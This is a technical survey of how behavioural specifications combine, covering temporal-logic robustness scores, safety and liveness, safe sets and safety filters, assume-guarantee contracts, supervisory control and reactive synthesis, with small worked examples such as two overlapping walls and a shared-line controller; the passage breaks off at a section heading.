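# Combining behavioural specifications for dynamical systems, neural policies and language models

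## Permitted trajectories and what it means to combine them

A behavioural specification states what a system may do over time. Examples are "the robot never enters the stairwell" and "no refund goes out before a manager has approved it". Engineers write specifications for aircraft, warehouse robots and computer programs, and more recently for software agents that run on language models. They usually write several for the same system. A delivery robot, for example, has to keep off the stairs, stay clear of people, find the right door and return to its charger before the battery dies, all in the same run. Combining specifications means working out what the whole list permits and whether any controller can satisfy it. Checking each requirement separately is not enough, because requirements that a controller can meet individually may be impossible to meet together.

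### Systems and specifications as sets of trajectories

A *state* is the list of quantities that determines what a system does next, given its later actions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of a small car on a race track with five numbers, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. In discrete time the rule is x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t)), and in continuous time it is a differential equation with a control input u. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

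A *policy* picks the next action from what the controller has observed. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) lets the policy depend on the entire history of states, which some tasks require. For example, if a robot must visit the loading bay and then the office, its next action in the corridor depends on whether it has already been to the bay. Running a policy once from one starting state yields one trajectory, called a *rollout*.

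A specification is then the set of permitted trajectories. Computer scientists settled on this view for programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

Jan Willems, a control theorist at the University of Groningen, described the systems themselves in the same way. In *Open Dynamical Systems and their Control* (1998), he defined a dynamical system as a set of times, a set of possible signal values, and a *behaviour*, the set of trajectories that obey the system's laws. Trentelman and Willems (2003), in *The Behavioral Approach as a Paradigm for Modelling Interconnected Systems*, call such a model an "exclusion law", which rules out some trajectories and allows the rest. The approach is still taught, for example in DISC's Dutch course *Behavioral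 Systems Theory* (2026) for 2026–2027.

Connecting two systems means intersecting their behaviours. Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, works through the example of a device that pulls an office door shut. One law relates the door's opening angle to the push of a hand and the force from the closer. The closer, a spring and a damper with some mass of its own, obeys another law about the same angle and force. When the two are connected, the only motions left are those that satisfy both laws. Intersection doesn't require deciding which variable is the input and which the output, as an engineer normally would. That question has no good answer here, since the door and closer act on each other symmetrically. *Generativity and Interactional Effects* (2019) gives the general rule that if two systems have behaviours B₁ and B₂ within the same universe of outcomes, their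 interconnection has behaviour B₁ ∩ B₂.

On this view, a controller is a second system attached to the first, and it acts only by removing trajectories. *Behavioural Approach to Distributed Control of Interconnected Systems* (2021) builds a design method on this idea. Requirements can also be treated as sets of trajectories, so the conjunction of two specifications is the intersection of their sets. However, a controller cannot remove arbitrary trajectories. Willems counted a controller as admissible only if it leaves outside disturbances free, as a thermostat restricts what the boiler does but not the weather. The intersection of all the requirements can therefore contain many trajectories and still be impossible for any controller to achieve.

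### Formulas and scores

Few specifications are short enough to write out as a list of trajectories, so people write formulas instead. Temporal logic adds a few operators about time to the ordinary AND, OR and NOT. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is its discrete-time form, and signal temporal logic (STL) is its form for real-valued signals, with operators that can include deadlines. In the version used by So and colleagues, only *next* and *until* are basic, so "eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ".

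A formula is either true or false of a trajectory, which is often too coarse. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) compare two signals that both satisfy "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within two time units". One satisfies it by a wide margin, but the other satisfies it so narrowly that a little noise causes a violation. To capture this difference, they define a numerical *robustness score*. For a simple condition such as "the position lies in region R", the score is the distance from the position to the region's boundary, positive inside and negative outside. The score of a longer formula is computed from the scores of its parts.

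| Formula | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| φ AND ψ | the arm is still and the gripper is closed | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ OR ψ | the left exit or the right exit is clear | the larger of the two scores |
| next φ | the light is green one step from now | the score of φ one step later |
| always φ | the robot is outside the stairwell at every step | the minimum of φ's score over time |
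| eventually φ | the robot is at its charger at some step | the maximum of φ's score over time |
| φ until ψ | the money stays put until the manager approves | the maximum, over moments t, of the smaller of ψ's score at t and φ's lowest score before t |

NOT flips the sign of the score. If a signal has a positive score ε, any other signal that stays within ε of it at every moment also satisfies the formula.

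The score has limits that matter once formulas get long. Fainekos and Pappas prove that it never overstates the true margin, but it can understate it. Suppose a signal sits at 0 and the formula is "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". The signal could move almost 2 in either direction and still satisfy the formula, because the two intervals overlap and together cover −2 to 2. Yet the score is 1, because OR takes the larger of the two intervals' separate margins. The score equals the true margin for a satisfied formula that contains only AND and "always", with NOT at most on the simple conditions. Conventions differ for a score of exactly zero. Fainekos and Pappas leave it undecided, because a distance of zero does not show whether the boundary belongs to the region, whereas So and colleagues count it as satisfaction. Taking a minimum also makes the score depend on how margins in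 different units are scaled. If one requirement has a margin in metres and another in degrees, the designer's choice of scale determines which counts as the worst.

### Safety and liveness

Specifications can be split into a "never" part and an "eventually" part, which combine differently. A set of permitted trajectories is a *safety property*, as Alpern and Schneider define it, if every trajectory outside the set has some finite beginning whose continuations are all outside the set too. It is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has some continuation in the set. "Never enter the stairwell" is a safety property, and "reach the charger eventually" is a liveness property.

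Many specifications are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every specification is the intersection of one of each. For example, the "until" formula "the money stays put until the manager approves" requires that no money moves before approval (safety) and that approval eventually comes (liveness). If the manager never answers, the trajectory violates the formula even if no refund is ever issued. A designer who only wants to forbid early refunds needs only the safety property.

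The intersection of two safety properties is a safety property, but the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. For example, "from some point on the light stays red for ever" and "from some point on the light stays green for ever" are both liveness properties, because each can still be satisfied after any finite beginning, yet no trajectory satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider mention in a footnote that G. Plotkin, whose topological account of safety and liveness they used, was unhappy with their definition for this reason.

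Both definitions range over all continuations, including ones that the machine cannot physically perform. For example, a truck without brakes that is ten metres from a wall has not yet violated a requirement to avoid hitting it, and the definitions allow a continuation in which the truck stops in time. Checking whether the truck can follow that continuation requires a model of its dynamics.

### Permitted sets, safe sets and filters

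The *permitted set* contains the states that the specification allows at this moment. On Wang and colleagues' race track, these are the states in which the car is between the track boundaries, its speed is between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second, and its turn rate is within bounds. All other states form the *failure set*. A car ten centimetres from the edge and heading straight for it at full speed is still in the permitted set, but it will leave the track because it can slow by at most one metre per second each second and cannot turn in time within its steering limits.

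*Safe Value Functions* (2021) draws the consequence: it is not enough to make a controller stay out of the failure set at each step, because the controller may arrive at a state where every option leads to failure. What the controller needs is the *safe set*, the states from which some control keeps the system in the permitted set for as long as required. In symbols, with K for the permitted set,

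Safe(K) is the set of states x from which some control u keeps the trajectory in K at all times.

Mathematicians call the safe set the viability kernel of K. Wang and colleagues use "safe set" for any set inside K in which a controller can keep the system, and call the largest of these the maximal safe set. Here, "safe set" always means the largest one.

A *safety filter* can keep a system inside a known safe set even when the policy controlling it is untrusted. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the filter consists of a fallback policy that keeps the system inside the safe set, a monitor that checks each action the main policy proposes, and an intervention rule that replaces any action that fails the check. The rule may switch to the fallback at the edge of the safe set, or it may substitute the acceptable action closest to the proposed one, as filters built from barrier functions do. A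 filter enforces only the properties its monitor checks. When So and colleagues flew a small drone with a filter for safety alone, the drone stayed safe but violated the rest of its specification.

### Two walls

A vehicle moves forward, in the x direction, at a fixed speed of 1. It can also move sideways, in the y direction, at any speed up to 1. Two overlapping walls stand at x = 1. Wall A blocks y between −2 and 0.5, and wall B blocks y between −0.5 and 2. Touching the edge of a wall counts as getting past it.

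Suppose the vehicle is at x = 0. It reaches the walls after one unit of time, and by then y can have changed by at most 1 in either direction.

- To avoid A alone, it must cross at y ≥ 0.5 or y ≤ −2. It can do so if it starts at y ≥ −0.5 or y ≤ −1.
- To avoid B alone, it must cross at y ≤ −0.5 or y ≥ 2. It can do so if it starts at y ≤ 0.5 or y ≥ 1.
- To avoid both, it must cross at y ≥ 2 or y ≤ −2, since together the walls block everything in between. It can do so only if it starts with |y| ≥ 1.

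Starting positions between −0.5 and 0.5 pass both separate tests but fail the joint one. From y = 0, the vehicle can get past A by steering towards positive y and past B by steering towards negative y, but it cannot steer both ways at once.

The robustness score leads to the same conclusion. From y = 0, the best achievable score for "avoid A" is 0.5, with a crossing at y = 1, and the best for "avoid B" is also 0.5, with a crossing at y = −1. AND takes the minimum of the two scores along a single trajectory, and the best any single trajectory can achieve is −0.5, by going straight on. Taking the minimum of the two separate best scores would instead give 0.5, wrongly suggesting that the vehicle can avoid both. Even −0.5 understates the problem, because the vehicle at y = 0 is 2 units from the nearest gap.

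The mismatch is worse further back. At x = −0.5 the vehicle can avoid either wall alone from every value of y, but if |y| < 0.5 it cannot avoid hitting one of them. If the vehicle has a separate safety filter for each wall and drives along y = 0, a collision becomes unavoidable once it passes x = −1. Neither filter intervenes until x = 0.5, one and a half time units later, when one commands full speed towards positive y and the other commands full speed towards negative y.

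The general rule is an inclusion. For permitted sets K and L,

Safe(K ∩ L) ⊆ Safe(K) ∩ Safe(L).

A control that keeps the system in both K and L also keeps it in each one separately, so every state on the left is also on the right. The converse can fail because the right-hand side allows a different control for each requirement.

Roboticists met this rule when studying the states a robot must avoid, called inevitable collision states, from which every possible manoeuvre ends in a crash. *An Efficient and Generic 2D Inevitable Collision State-Checker* (Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard, 2008) computes them in a fixed order. For each manoeuvre, it first collects the states from which that manoeuvre hits any of the obstacles, and it then intersects these sets over all manoeuvres. Computing the inevitable collision states for each obstacle separately and taking the union misses states like y = 0 above.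 The standard calculation therefore has to start again from scratch whenever another object turns up, as *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles* (Althoff, Brand and colleagues, 2011) points out. That paper's modified version adds obstacles in sequence.

The same effect can occur without walls. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) gives a smaller example with two quantities that must both stay between −1 and 1. The first changes at rate x₁ + u and the second at rate x₂ − u, with u between −1 and 1. When both quantities are at 1, holding the first there requires u = −1 and holding the second requires u = +1, so no single input can do both. If each quantity had its own input, the safe set would be exactly the combination of the two separate safe sets.

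The conflict also tends to disappear for a machine that can stop, because a robot at rest and clear of fixed obstacles satisfies every rule against hitting them. The conflict returns once the specification includes a target that the robot must move to reach. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that there may be states from which a controller can drive the system to its target, or keep it out of the failure set for ever, but not both.

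### Three questions about a combined specification

*Can all the requirements hold on some trajectory?* The answer depends only on the intersection. For the red and green lights, the answer is no for any machine. For the two walls, it is yes when the start is y = 1 and no when it is y = 0.

*Can a controller ensure it?* In the two-wall example this has the same answer, because only the steering affects the outcome. The answers differ if a gatekeeper may or may not lift both walls before the vehicle arrives. Some trajectory from y = 0 then satisfies every requirement, because the vehicle can drive straight through if the walls go up. The vehicle can guarantee that it avoids A, or that it avoids B, whatever the gatekeeper does, but it cannot guarantee both, because that depends on the gatekeeper lifting the walls. Computer scientists call a specification *realisable* if some controller can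 satisfy it whatever the environment does. In this example each requirement is realisable on its own, but their conjunction is satisfiable without being realisable.

Even if some controller can keep the system on permitted trajectories, a trained neural network or language model may not, and the methods for checking this soon become impractical as systems grow. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of the standard grid-based computation of safe sets at about five continuous state variables. Beyond that, researchers mostly train a second network to approximate the safe set, and then have to judge how far to trust that network.

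For a language model, even the state is hard to define. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the safety filter to conversation, using the example of an assistant whose advice involves a microwave. The filter should revise the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the reply is sent. The text of the original reply breaks no rule. Any failure would happen later, when the person acts on the advice, so the filter needs a model of what the person will do next.

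## Specifications of concurrent programs, 1977 to 1995, and the contracts that grew from them

Temporal logic came into computing as a way to reason about programs that are not supposed to stop. Until the 1970s, proving a program correct meant proving that, given a suitable input, it halts with the right output. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, pointed out that this approach ignored operating systems and real-time programs, for which halting is abnormal. An operating system has no final output to check, but its users need it to grant every request eventually, which is a requirement on the order of events along a trajectory.

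Pnueli sorted such claims by the number of moments in time they mention. An *invariance* mentions one. For example, at every moment, the program is not dividing by zero, or two processes are not both changing the same shared data. An *eventuality* mentions two. For example, whenever a request arrives, the system grants it at a later moment. Fairness between two users mentions four. If A asks for a resource and B asks after A, then A gets it at some later moment, and B does not get it at any moment before that.

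Invariance and eventuality need different proofs. To prove an invariance, it is enough to check that the condition holds at the start and that no single step can break it. To prove an eventuality, one finds a whole number that falls with every step until the event happens. The number cannot fall for ever, so the event must happen. Alpern and Schneider gave this difference as the reason for separating safety from liveness.

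### Splitting a specification into safety and liveness

Their theorem that every specification P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property has a short proof. The proof starts with the smallest safety property that contains P, written cl(P) here. It consists of P plus any trajectories outside P whose finite beginnings can each be continued to a trajectory in P. Let L be the set of all trajectories except these added ones. Then cl(P) ∩ L = P, and it remains to show that L is a liveness property.

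Suppose it is not. Then some finite beginning has no continuation in L, so all its continuations are added trajectories. Deleting them from cl(P) leaves a safety property, because that beginning is now enough to show that a trajectory is forbidden. The remaining set still contains P, because only added trajectories were deleted. But it is smaller than cl(P), which is the smallest safety property that contains P, so the supposition is false.

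For "the money stays put until the manager approves", the added trajectories are those in which the manager never approves and the money never moves.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that if a system has at least two states, every specification is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. For example, if the system includes a light that can be red or green, "never enter the stairwell" can be split into two requirements. The first is "never enter the stairwell, or from some point on the light stays red for ever", and the second is the same with green. Each is a liveness property, but the light cannot settle on both colours, so together they ban the stairwell. A list made up entirely of "eventually" requirements can therefore forbid something that no single requirement on it forbids.

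Adding an "eventually" requirement to a program can forbid moves that the program text allows. Abadi and Lamport, in *Composing Specifications* (1993), describe a program whose variable x starts at 0 and may move to 1 or 2, but can reach 3 only from 2. If the specification adds "x eventually equals 3", x can no longer move to 1. A compiler would have to work out in advance that this move is forbidden. Abadi and Lamport call a safety property and a specification that narrows it *machine-closed* when the narrowing forbids no such moves.

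### Components that depend on each other

Most components work correctly only if their environment behaves as assumed. A logic circuit, for example, is designed for input lines that each carry a 0 or a 1, and if a line sits at a voltage halfway between, the output can be anything. A specification for such a component therefore has two parts, an assumption E about the environment and a guarantee M that holds under that assumption. The difficulty arises when two components are each other's environment, because each guarantee then depends on the other.

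In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) use two tiny processes to show that the outcome depends on the kind of guarantee. The processes share two variables, c and d, which both start at 0. The c-process keeps copying d into c, and the d-process keeps copying c into d.

- *Always 0.* The c-process guarantees that c stays at 0, assuming that d does. The d-process guarantees that d stays at 0, assuming that c does. Run together, they keep both variables at 0.
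- *Eventually 1.* The c-process guarantees that c eventually equals 1, assuming that d eventually does, and the d-process guarantees the converse. The same two programs meet these specifications too. Run together, they still leave both variables at 0 for ever, so neither variable ever reaches 1.

The "always 0" conclusion holds for any two programs that meet those specifications, because the process that changed its variable first would have broken its guarantee while the other variable was still 0. This argument does not work for "eventually 1", because with failures of that kind, which Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission", there is no moment at which either process first goes wrong.

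In ordinary logic, "if d stays at 0, so does c" and "if c stays at 0, so does d" imply only that both stay at 0 or neither does, so even the "always 0" conclusion does not follow. Jonsson and Tsay, in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, identify this as the problem with writing such specifications as plain implications. Plain implications leave out time, and with it the fact that a process has to act without knowing what the other will do next.

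The rule in *Composing Specifications* makes use of this. Suppose component 1 guarantees M₁ under assumption E₁, component 2 guarantees M₂ under assumption E₂, and E describes how everything outside the pair behaves. If

E ∩ cl(M₁) ∩ cl(M₂) ⊆ E₁ ∩ E₂,

then the pair guarantees M₁ ∩ M₂ under E. In other words, the outside world and the safety parts of the two guarantees must together secure both assumptions. The guarantees may include liveness, but the assumptions must be safety properties that only the component's environment can violate, and the two components must be distinct.

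The assumption "eventually 1" fails the rule's condition on assumptions. Abadi and Lamport show that a designer can usually move a liveness assumption into the guarantee. The c-process then assumes nothing and guarantees that if d eventually equals 1, so does c. The rule now applies, but it yields only this conditional statement and the matching one for d, and both hold if c and d stay at 0 forever.

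Some trajectories satisfy "E implies M" even though the component breaks M and the environment breaks E only afterwards. A component cannot rely on the environment to break E later, so the 1993 theorem restricts each specification to its *realisable part*, the trajectories that a component can produce while following a strategy that is certain to satisfy the specification. Abadi and Lamport thought that a formula for the realisable part would usually be very difficult to derive.

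In 1995 they built the restriction into the specification instead. The guarantee M must hold at least one step longer than the assumption E, so for every n, if E holds for the first n states, M holds for the first n + 1. This change does not affect which components can meet a specification, but it turns the circular argument into an ordinary induction. With n = 0, both guarantees hold in the first state. If both hold for the first n states, then both assumptions do too, so both guarantees hold for the first n + 1.

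The extra step matters because without it both processes could meet their specifications with both outputs wrong. If each guarantee had to last only *as long as* its assumption, and c and d both jumped to 1 at step 5, each process would have kept its guarantee exactly as long as the other did. The weaker wording is enough only if no single step can break an assumption and a guarantee together, for instance because the components take turns. The idea itself goes back to Misra and Chandy's 1981 work on processes that exchange messages, and Jonsson and Tsay later expressed it in standard LTL with operators that refer to the past.

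Simultaneous steps also cause a problem in Abadi and Lamport's larger example. Two queues in series, each holding up to N items, should behave like one queue that holds 2N + 1, because the channel between them can hold one more item. The proof fails at first because neither queue's specification mentions the far end of the other, so nothing prevents both ends from changing in the same step. Abadi and Lamport had to add an assumption that different components never change their outputs at the same time.

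In "Conjoining Specifications" (1995), Abadi and Lamport said they had applied their rule for composing components only to toy examples. They expected a companion rule, for splitting a known system into components, to be more useful. Kurshan and Lamport had used that second rule in a partly automated proof about a multiplier circuit.

### Blocking and receptiveness

These rules treat composition as intersection, as Willems did for physical systems, and an intersection can be empty. Alur and Henzinger's *Local Liveness for Compositional Modeling of Fair Reactive Systems* explains how this can make a proof rule unsound. Suppose a designer wants to show that programs S₁ and S₂, run together, satisfy the simpler descriptions T₁ and T₂. The rule is to check that S₁ together with T₂ satisfies T₁, and that T₁ together with S₂ satisfies T₂. If T₁ and T₂ are both the empty set, both checks succeed,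 because each intersection is empty and the empty set is contained in every set. By this rule, S₁ and S₂ would have no joint trajectories, even if they do.

Two components that each look sensible can have specifications with an empty intersection. Suppose one component sets y and another sets z at the same instant. If one specification requires y always to equal z and the other requires them always to differ, each allows many trajectories but no trajectory satisfies both. Each component rules out values that the other should be free to choose. Alur and Henzinger therefore require every component to have a next move whatever its environment does. For safety properties, this requirement ensures that components that can each run alone can also run together.

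Liveness needs the stronger condition of *receptiveness*, which means that the environment cannot, at any point in a run, prevent the component from fulfilling its liveness requirement. Abadi and Lamport define this condition with a game in which the environment chooses the starting state and then the two sides take turns. The environment may add any finite number of steps per turn, while the component may add one step or none. A specification is realisable if the component has a winning strategy, and receptive if every trajectory in it can result from one. A receptive specification therefore contains no trajectories on which the component succeeds only because the environment made poor moves.

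A common fairness condition fails this test. For example, it may require a robot to board a lift again and again if the door opens again and again. The environment can open and shut the door within a single turn, so the robot always finds it shut. The robot can meet the condition only under the assumption that an open door stays open until the robot boards.

Abadi and Lamport prove that if two *separate* components have realisable specifications, their combination is realisable too. The example of red and green requirements on a single light shows that the proof does not extend to two specifications of the same component. Abadi and Plotkin note in *A Logical View of Composition* that the circular rule is also unsound for a single component, when M₁ and M₂ are the same property of the same process. Every program satisfies "if M, then M", so the rule would imply that every program satisfies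 M.

Safety properties are an exception. Abadi and Plotkin observe that if one process is the only one that can violate each of two safety properties, it is also the only one that can violate their conjunction. A program can satisfy any number of such properties by doing nothing, just as a robot can avoid every fixed obstacle by standing still.

Alur and Henzinger also found a class of liveness requirements that combine safely on one component. A requirement is *locally live* if its defender can always win a game in which two players take turns to extend a trajectory by a finite stretch. "Red infinitely often" is locally live because the defender can add a red state on every turn, but "red for ever from some point on" is not, because the opponent can keep adding green. Any two locally live requirements are locally live together, since the defender can attend to them in turn. For k requirements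 of a standard form, checking local liveness, or its counterpart for components with an environment, takes time proportional to k, whereas checking receptiveness takes time exponential in k. The designer can still express "red for ever from some point on", but has to add to the model a state from which the light never turns green again.

### Contracts for engineered systems

A car maker that buys parts from several suppliers needs a specification for each part and a way to calculate what the assembled parts will do. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) develops a general theory for this purpose. One of its main forms is the assume-guarantee contract C = (A, G), a pair of trajectory sets. In the formulas below, a component M is the set of trajectories it can exhibit, and ¬X is the set of all trajectories outside X. All the formulas except the test for satisfaction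 assume that contracts are *saturated*, meaning that G has been enlarged to G ∪ ¬A. This does not change which components satisfy the contract.

| Operation | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | M ∩ A ⊆ G | component M meets the contract |
| Refinement, C₁ ≼ C₂ | A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂ | a part built to C₁ can replace one built to C₂ |
| Composition, C₁ ⊗ C₂ | assumption (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ | two components connected |
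| Conjunction, C₁ ∧ C₂ | assumption A₁ ∪ A₂, guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ | two requirements on one component |
| Quotient, C₁ / C₂ | assumption A₁ ∩ G₂, guarantee (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂) | the part still missing when C₁ is the goal and C₂ is in hand |

The conjunction of two contracts C₁ and C₂ is the weakest contract that refines both. Formal Methods Europe's *book review contracts for system design* (2020) describes conjunction as a way to merge different viewpoints on the same system or component, for example one engineer's timing requirements and another's limits on heat.

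A small example shows how conjunction differs from composition. A *raiser* has the contract "if the input is at least 0, the output is at least the input". A *limiter* has the contract "if the input is at least 0, the output is at most 5". When they are connected in series, x enters the raiser, y passes from the raiser to the limiter, and z comes out. The customer only has to ensure that x is at least 0. The raiser then makes y at least 0, as the limiter assumes, so z is at most 5. If x is 7, both contracts can be met with y = 7 and z = 5. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) in the composed assumption relieves the customer of responsibility for y. If x is at least 0 and y is negative, the raiser has broken its contract, so the trajectory still counts as one on which the customer has met its obligation.

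When both requirements apply to one component with input x and output y, y must be at least x and at most 5 whenever x is at least 0. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, the first by copying the input and the second by always producing 0. Some trajectories satisfy both, such as a constant input of 3 with a constant output of 4. But an input of 7 leaves no possible output, so no component can satisfy both for every input. The test for satisfaction in the table does not detect this, because a set of trajectories that leaves out every input above 5 passes it. Such a "component" blocks its environment, and a designer who wants to exclude it must also require receptiveness.

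The formulas don't include the induction on steps either. Composing the two "always 0" contracts gives a guarantee that either both variables stay at 0 or neither does, under the assumption that at least one does. Proving that both stay at 0 still requires the 1995 reading, in which the guarantee outlasts the assumption.

Recent work has mostly aimed to automate these calculations. In the series example, the composed contract still contains y, which the customer never sees. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) treats removing such internal variables as a separate problem, which is to find a condition without y that, given what is known about the context, still implies the original one. In the example, the raiser's contract together with "x is at least 0" implies "y is at least 0", so the condition on x can replace the one on y. The paper does this for GR(1) formulas, a fragment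 of LTL built from starting conditions, rules for single steps and "infinitely often" requirements. It uses the contract algebra behind Pacti, a tool for calculating with contracts.

Other researchers start from the whole system and work down, which Abadi and Lamport expected to be the more beneficial direction. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) splits one temporal logic specification into contracts for parts of a network, however the designer divides it. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses the quotient to specify what one software agent should delegate to another. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) applies Pnueli's method for invariances, the search for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, one component at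 a time. Joining the separate proofs requires a "bridge formula" that one component guarantees and the other assumes, and the paper proves the resulting rule sound for safety properties.

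## Combining requirements on one controller: supervisors, synthesis and run-time enforcement since 1987

Pnueli's proof methods require an existing program. In the late 1980s, control theorists and computer scientists separately tried to construct a controller directly from its requirements, or show that none exists. The two groups reached different answers about when a designer can handle multiple requirements one at a time, because their controllers can do different things.

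### Supervisors that forbid events

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham introduced the control theorists' version in 1987 for systems whose state changes through discrete events, such as a factory machine that starts a part, finishes it, breaks down or returns from repair. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) describes a *supervisor* that watches these events and decides after each one which events to forbid next. The supervisor can forbid only some events. It can keep a machine from starting another part, for example, but it cannot prevent a breakdown. It also cannot force an event to happen.

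In this theory a trajectory is a finite string of events, and a specification is a set of strings, called a *language*. Let L be the set of all strings that the system can produce without a supervisor, and let pref(K) be the set of all beginnings of strings in K, including the complete strings. A language K is *controllable* if

for every w in pref(K) and every uncontrollable event u, if wu is in L, then wu is in pref(K).

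An uncontrollable event can then never take the system outside what K permits. If K fails the test, the designer can shrink it. The union of controllable languages is controllable, so every K contains a single largest controllable language, and the supervisor that enforces it forbids no more than necessary. Ramadge and Wonham compute this language by repeatedly deleting strings that an uncontrollable event could extend beyond what is still permitted. If the system has m states and the automaton for K has n, the deletions end after at most mn rounds.

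A supervisor could satisfy many requirements by forbidding everything. To rule this out, Ramadge and Wonham mark the states in which a task is complete, and they call a system *nonblocking* if it can always reach one of them. Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where each door admits only the cat or only the mouse. The supervisor can shut any door except one. It has to keep the animals from ever being in the same room, while leaving both able to return to where they started. There are 25 joint positions, but the supervisor needs only two states. Once the cat leaves its room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. Once the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse enter only rooms from which the mouse can get back.

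In *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (1988), Wonham and Ramadge studied when a designer can build one supervisor per requirement and run them side by side, so that an event happens only if every supervisor allows it. This can save a lot of work, because checking that an n-state requirement is controllable takes time proportional to nm, whereas checking the conjunction of two takes time proportional to n²m, and each further requirement in the conjunction multiplies the time by n.

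The shortcut is exact for "never" requirements, whose languages contain every prefix of every permitted string. Ramadge and Wonham show that intersecting the largest controllable parts of two such languages gives the largest controllable part of their intersection. The corresponding equation did not hold for the two walls because the vehicle, unlike a supervised system, could not stand still.

Prohibitions can still add up to a deadlock, which matters once the system has tasks to complete. Two nonblocking supervisors that enforce K₁ and K₂ remain nonblocking together exactly when

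pref(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pref(K₁) ∩ pref(K₂).

Languages that satisfy this equation are *nonconflicting*. Every beginning that they share is also the beginning of a complete string that they share.

Two requirements can conflict in a system with only three events. Suppose a robot can pick up a parcel (a), drive home (b) or drive to the depot (c), and each run ends after one drive. The first requirement is that every run ends at home. The second is that the robot drives to the depot if it has a parcel and home if it is empty. The permitted languages are {ab, b} and {ac, b}, so both supervisors allow a as the first event. After a, the first supervisor forbids c and the second forbids b, so the robot is stuck with the parcel. Both languages contain a string that starts with a, but the only complete string they share is b.

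A designer can test for such conflicts. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* describes the usual repair, adding another supervisor, called a *coordinator*, that removes the conflict while forbidding as little as possible. In the example, the coordinator stops the robot from picking up the parcel. But if a colleague loads the parcel and the robot cannot refuse it, a is uncontrollable and no coordinator can remove the conflict. A supervisor can still enforce each requirement alone, and the string b still satisfies both, but no supervisor can enforce both together.

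Whether two languages conflict depends on which continuations remain possible, so inspecting trajectories one at a time cannot determine it. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) therefore uses "obliging games" instead of translating the condition into an ordinary temporal formula. In these games, the controller must win while leaving the other player able to complete its own tasks.

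### Synthesis as a game

The computer scientists had in mind circuits, which must set their outputs at every clock tick. A circuit can therefore cause events but cannot refrain from acting. Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing such a circuit from a logical specification in 1957, and Pnueli and Roni Rosner took it up for LTL in 1989. Two earlier attempts at synthesis from temporal logic had only looked for a trajectory that satisfies the formula. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues point out in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2011) that this ignores the possibility that the environment acts as an adversary.

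*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes the problem as a game. At each step, the environment typically chooses the inputs, and then the controller chooses the outputs. The game goes on forever, and the controller wins if the resulting trajectory satisfies the formula. Checking realisability means checking whether the controller has a winning strategy.

Take a controller for a shared line. The environment sets two signals, *request* and *busy*, and the controller sets a third, *grant*. There are two requirements:

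- *Grant every request one step later:* always (request → next grant).
- *Never grant while the line is busy:* always (busy → not grant).

Each requirement is realisable on its own. For the first, the controller only has to remember whether a request arrived at the previous step. For the second, it can never grant. The pair is also satisfiable, since some trajectories meet both requirements, such as any on which no request arrives and the controller grants nothing. But the pair is not realisable, because the environment can send a request at step 1 and the busy signal at step 2, and the controller then has to both grant and not grant at step 2.

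The conflict disappears if the designer may assume that the line is never busy one step after a request, written always (request → next not busy). The controller then grants one step after each request and at no other time. No weaker condition on the inputs would be enough, because if the line is busy one step after a request, every choice of grants breaks a requirement.

Designers usually add such an assumption by giving the tool the formula "assumption implies requirements". As *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out, the controller then guarantees nothing on trajectories that violate the assumption. After one busy signal at the wrong moment, it would never again have to meet either requirement, even though it could easily grant the next day's requests.

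Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), showed how to compute a missing assumption automatically. In one of their examples, the environment can block all grants by sending a cancel signal at every step. It is enough to assume that the environment eventually drops the cancel signal while a request is waiting. Assuming that it never cancels would also work, but is far stronger than necessary. For a version in which the grant must come in the same step as the request, the solver described in *GIST* (2010) can compute the assumption that a request and a cancellation never coincide. Minimal safety assumptions can be computed efficiently, but finding a minimal liveness assumption is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely.

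### What a conjunction costs

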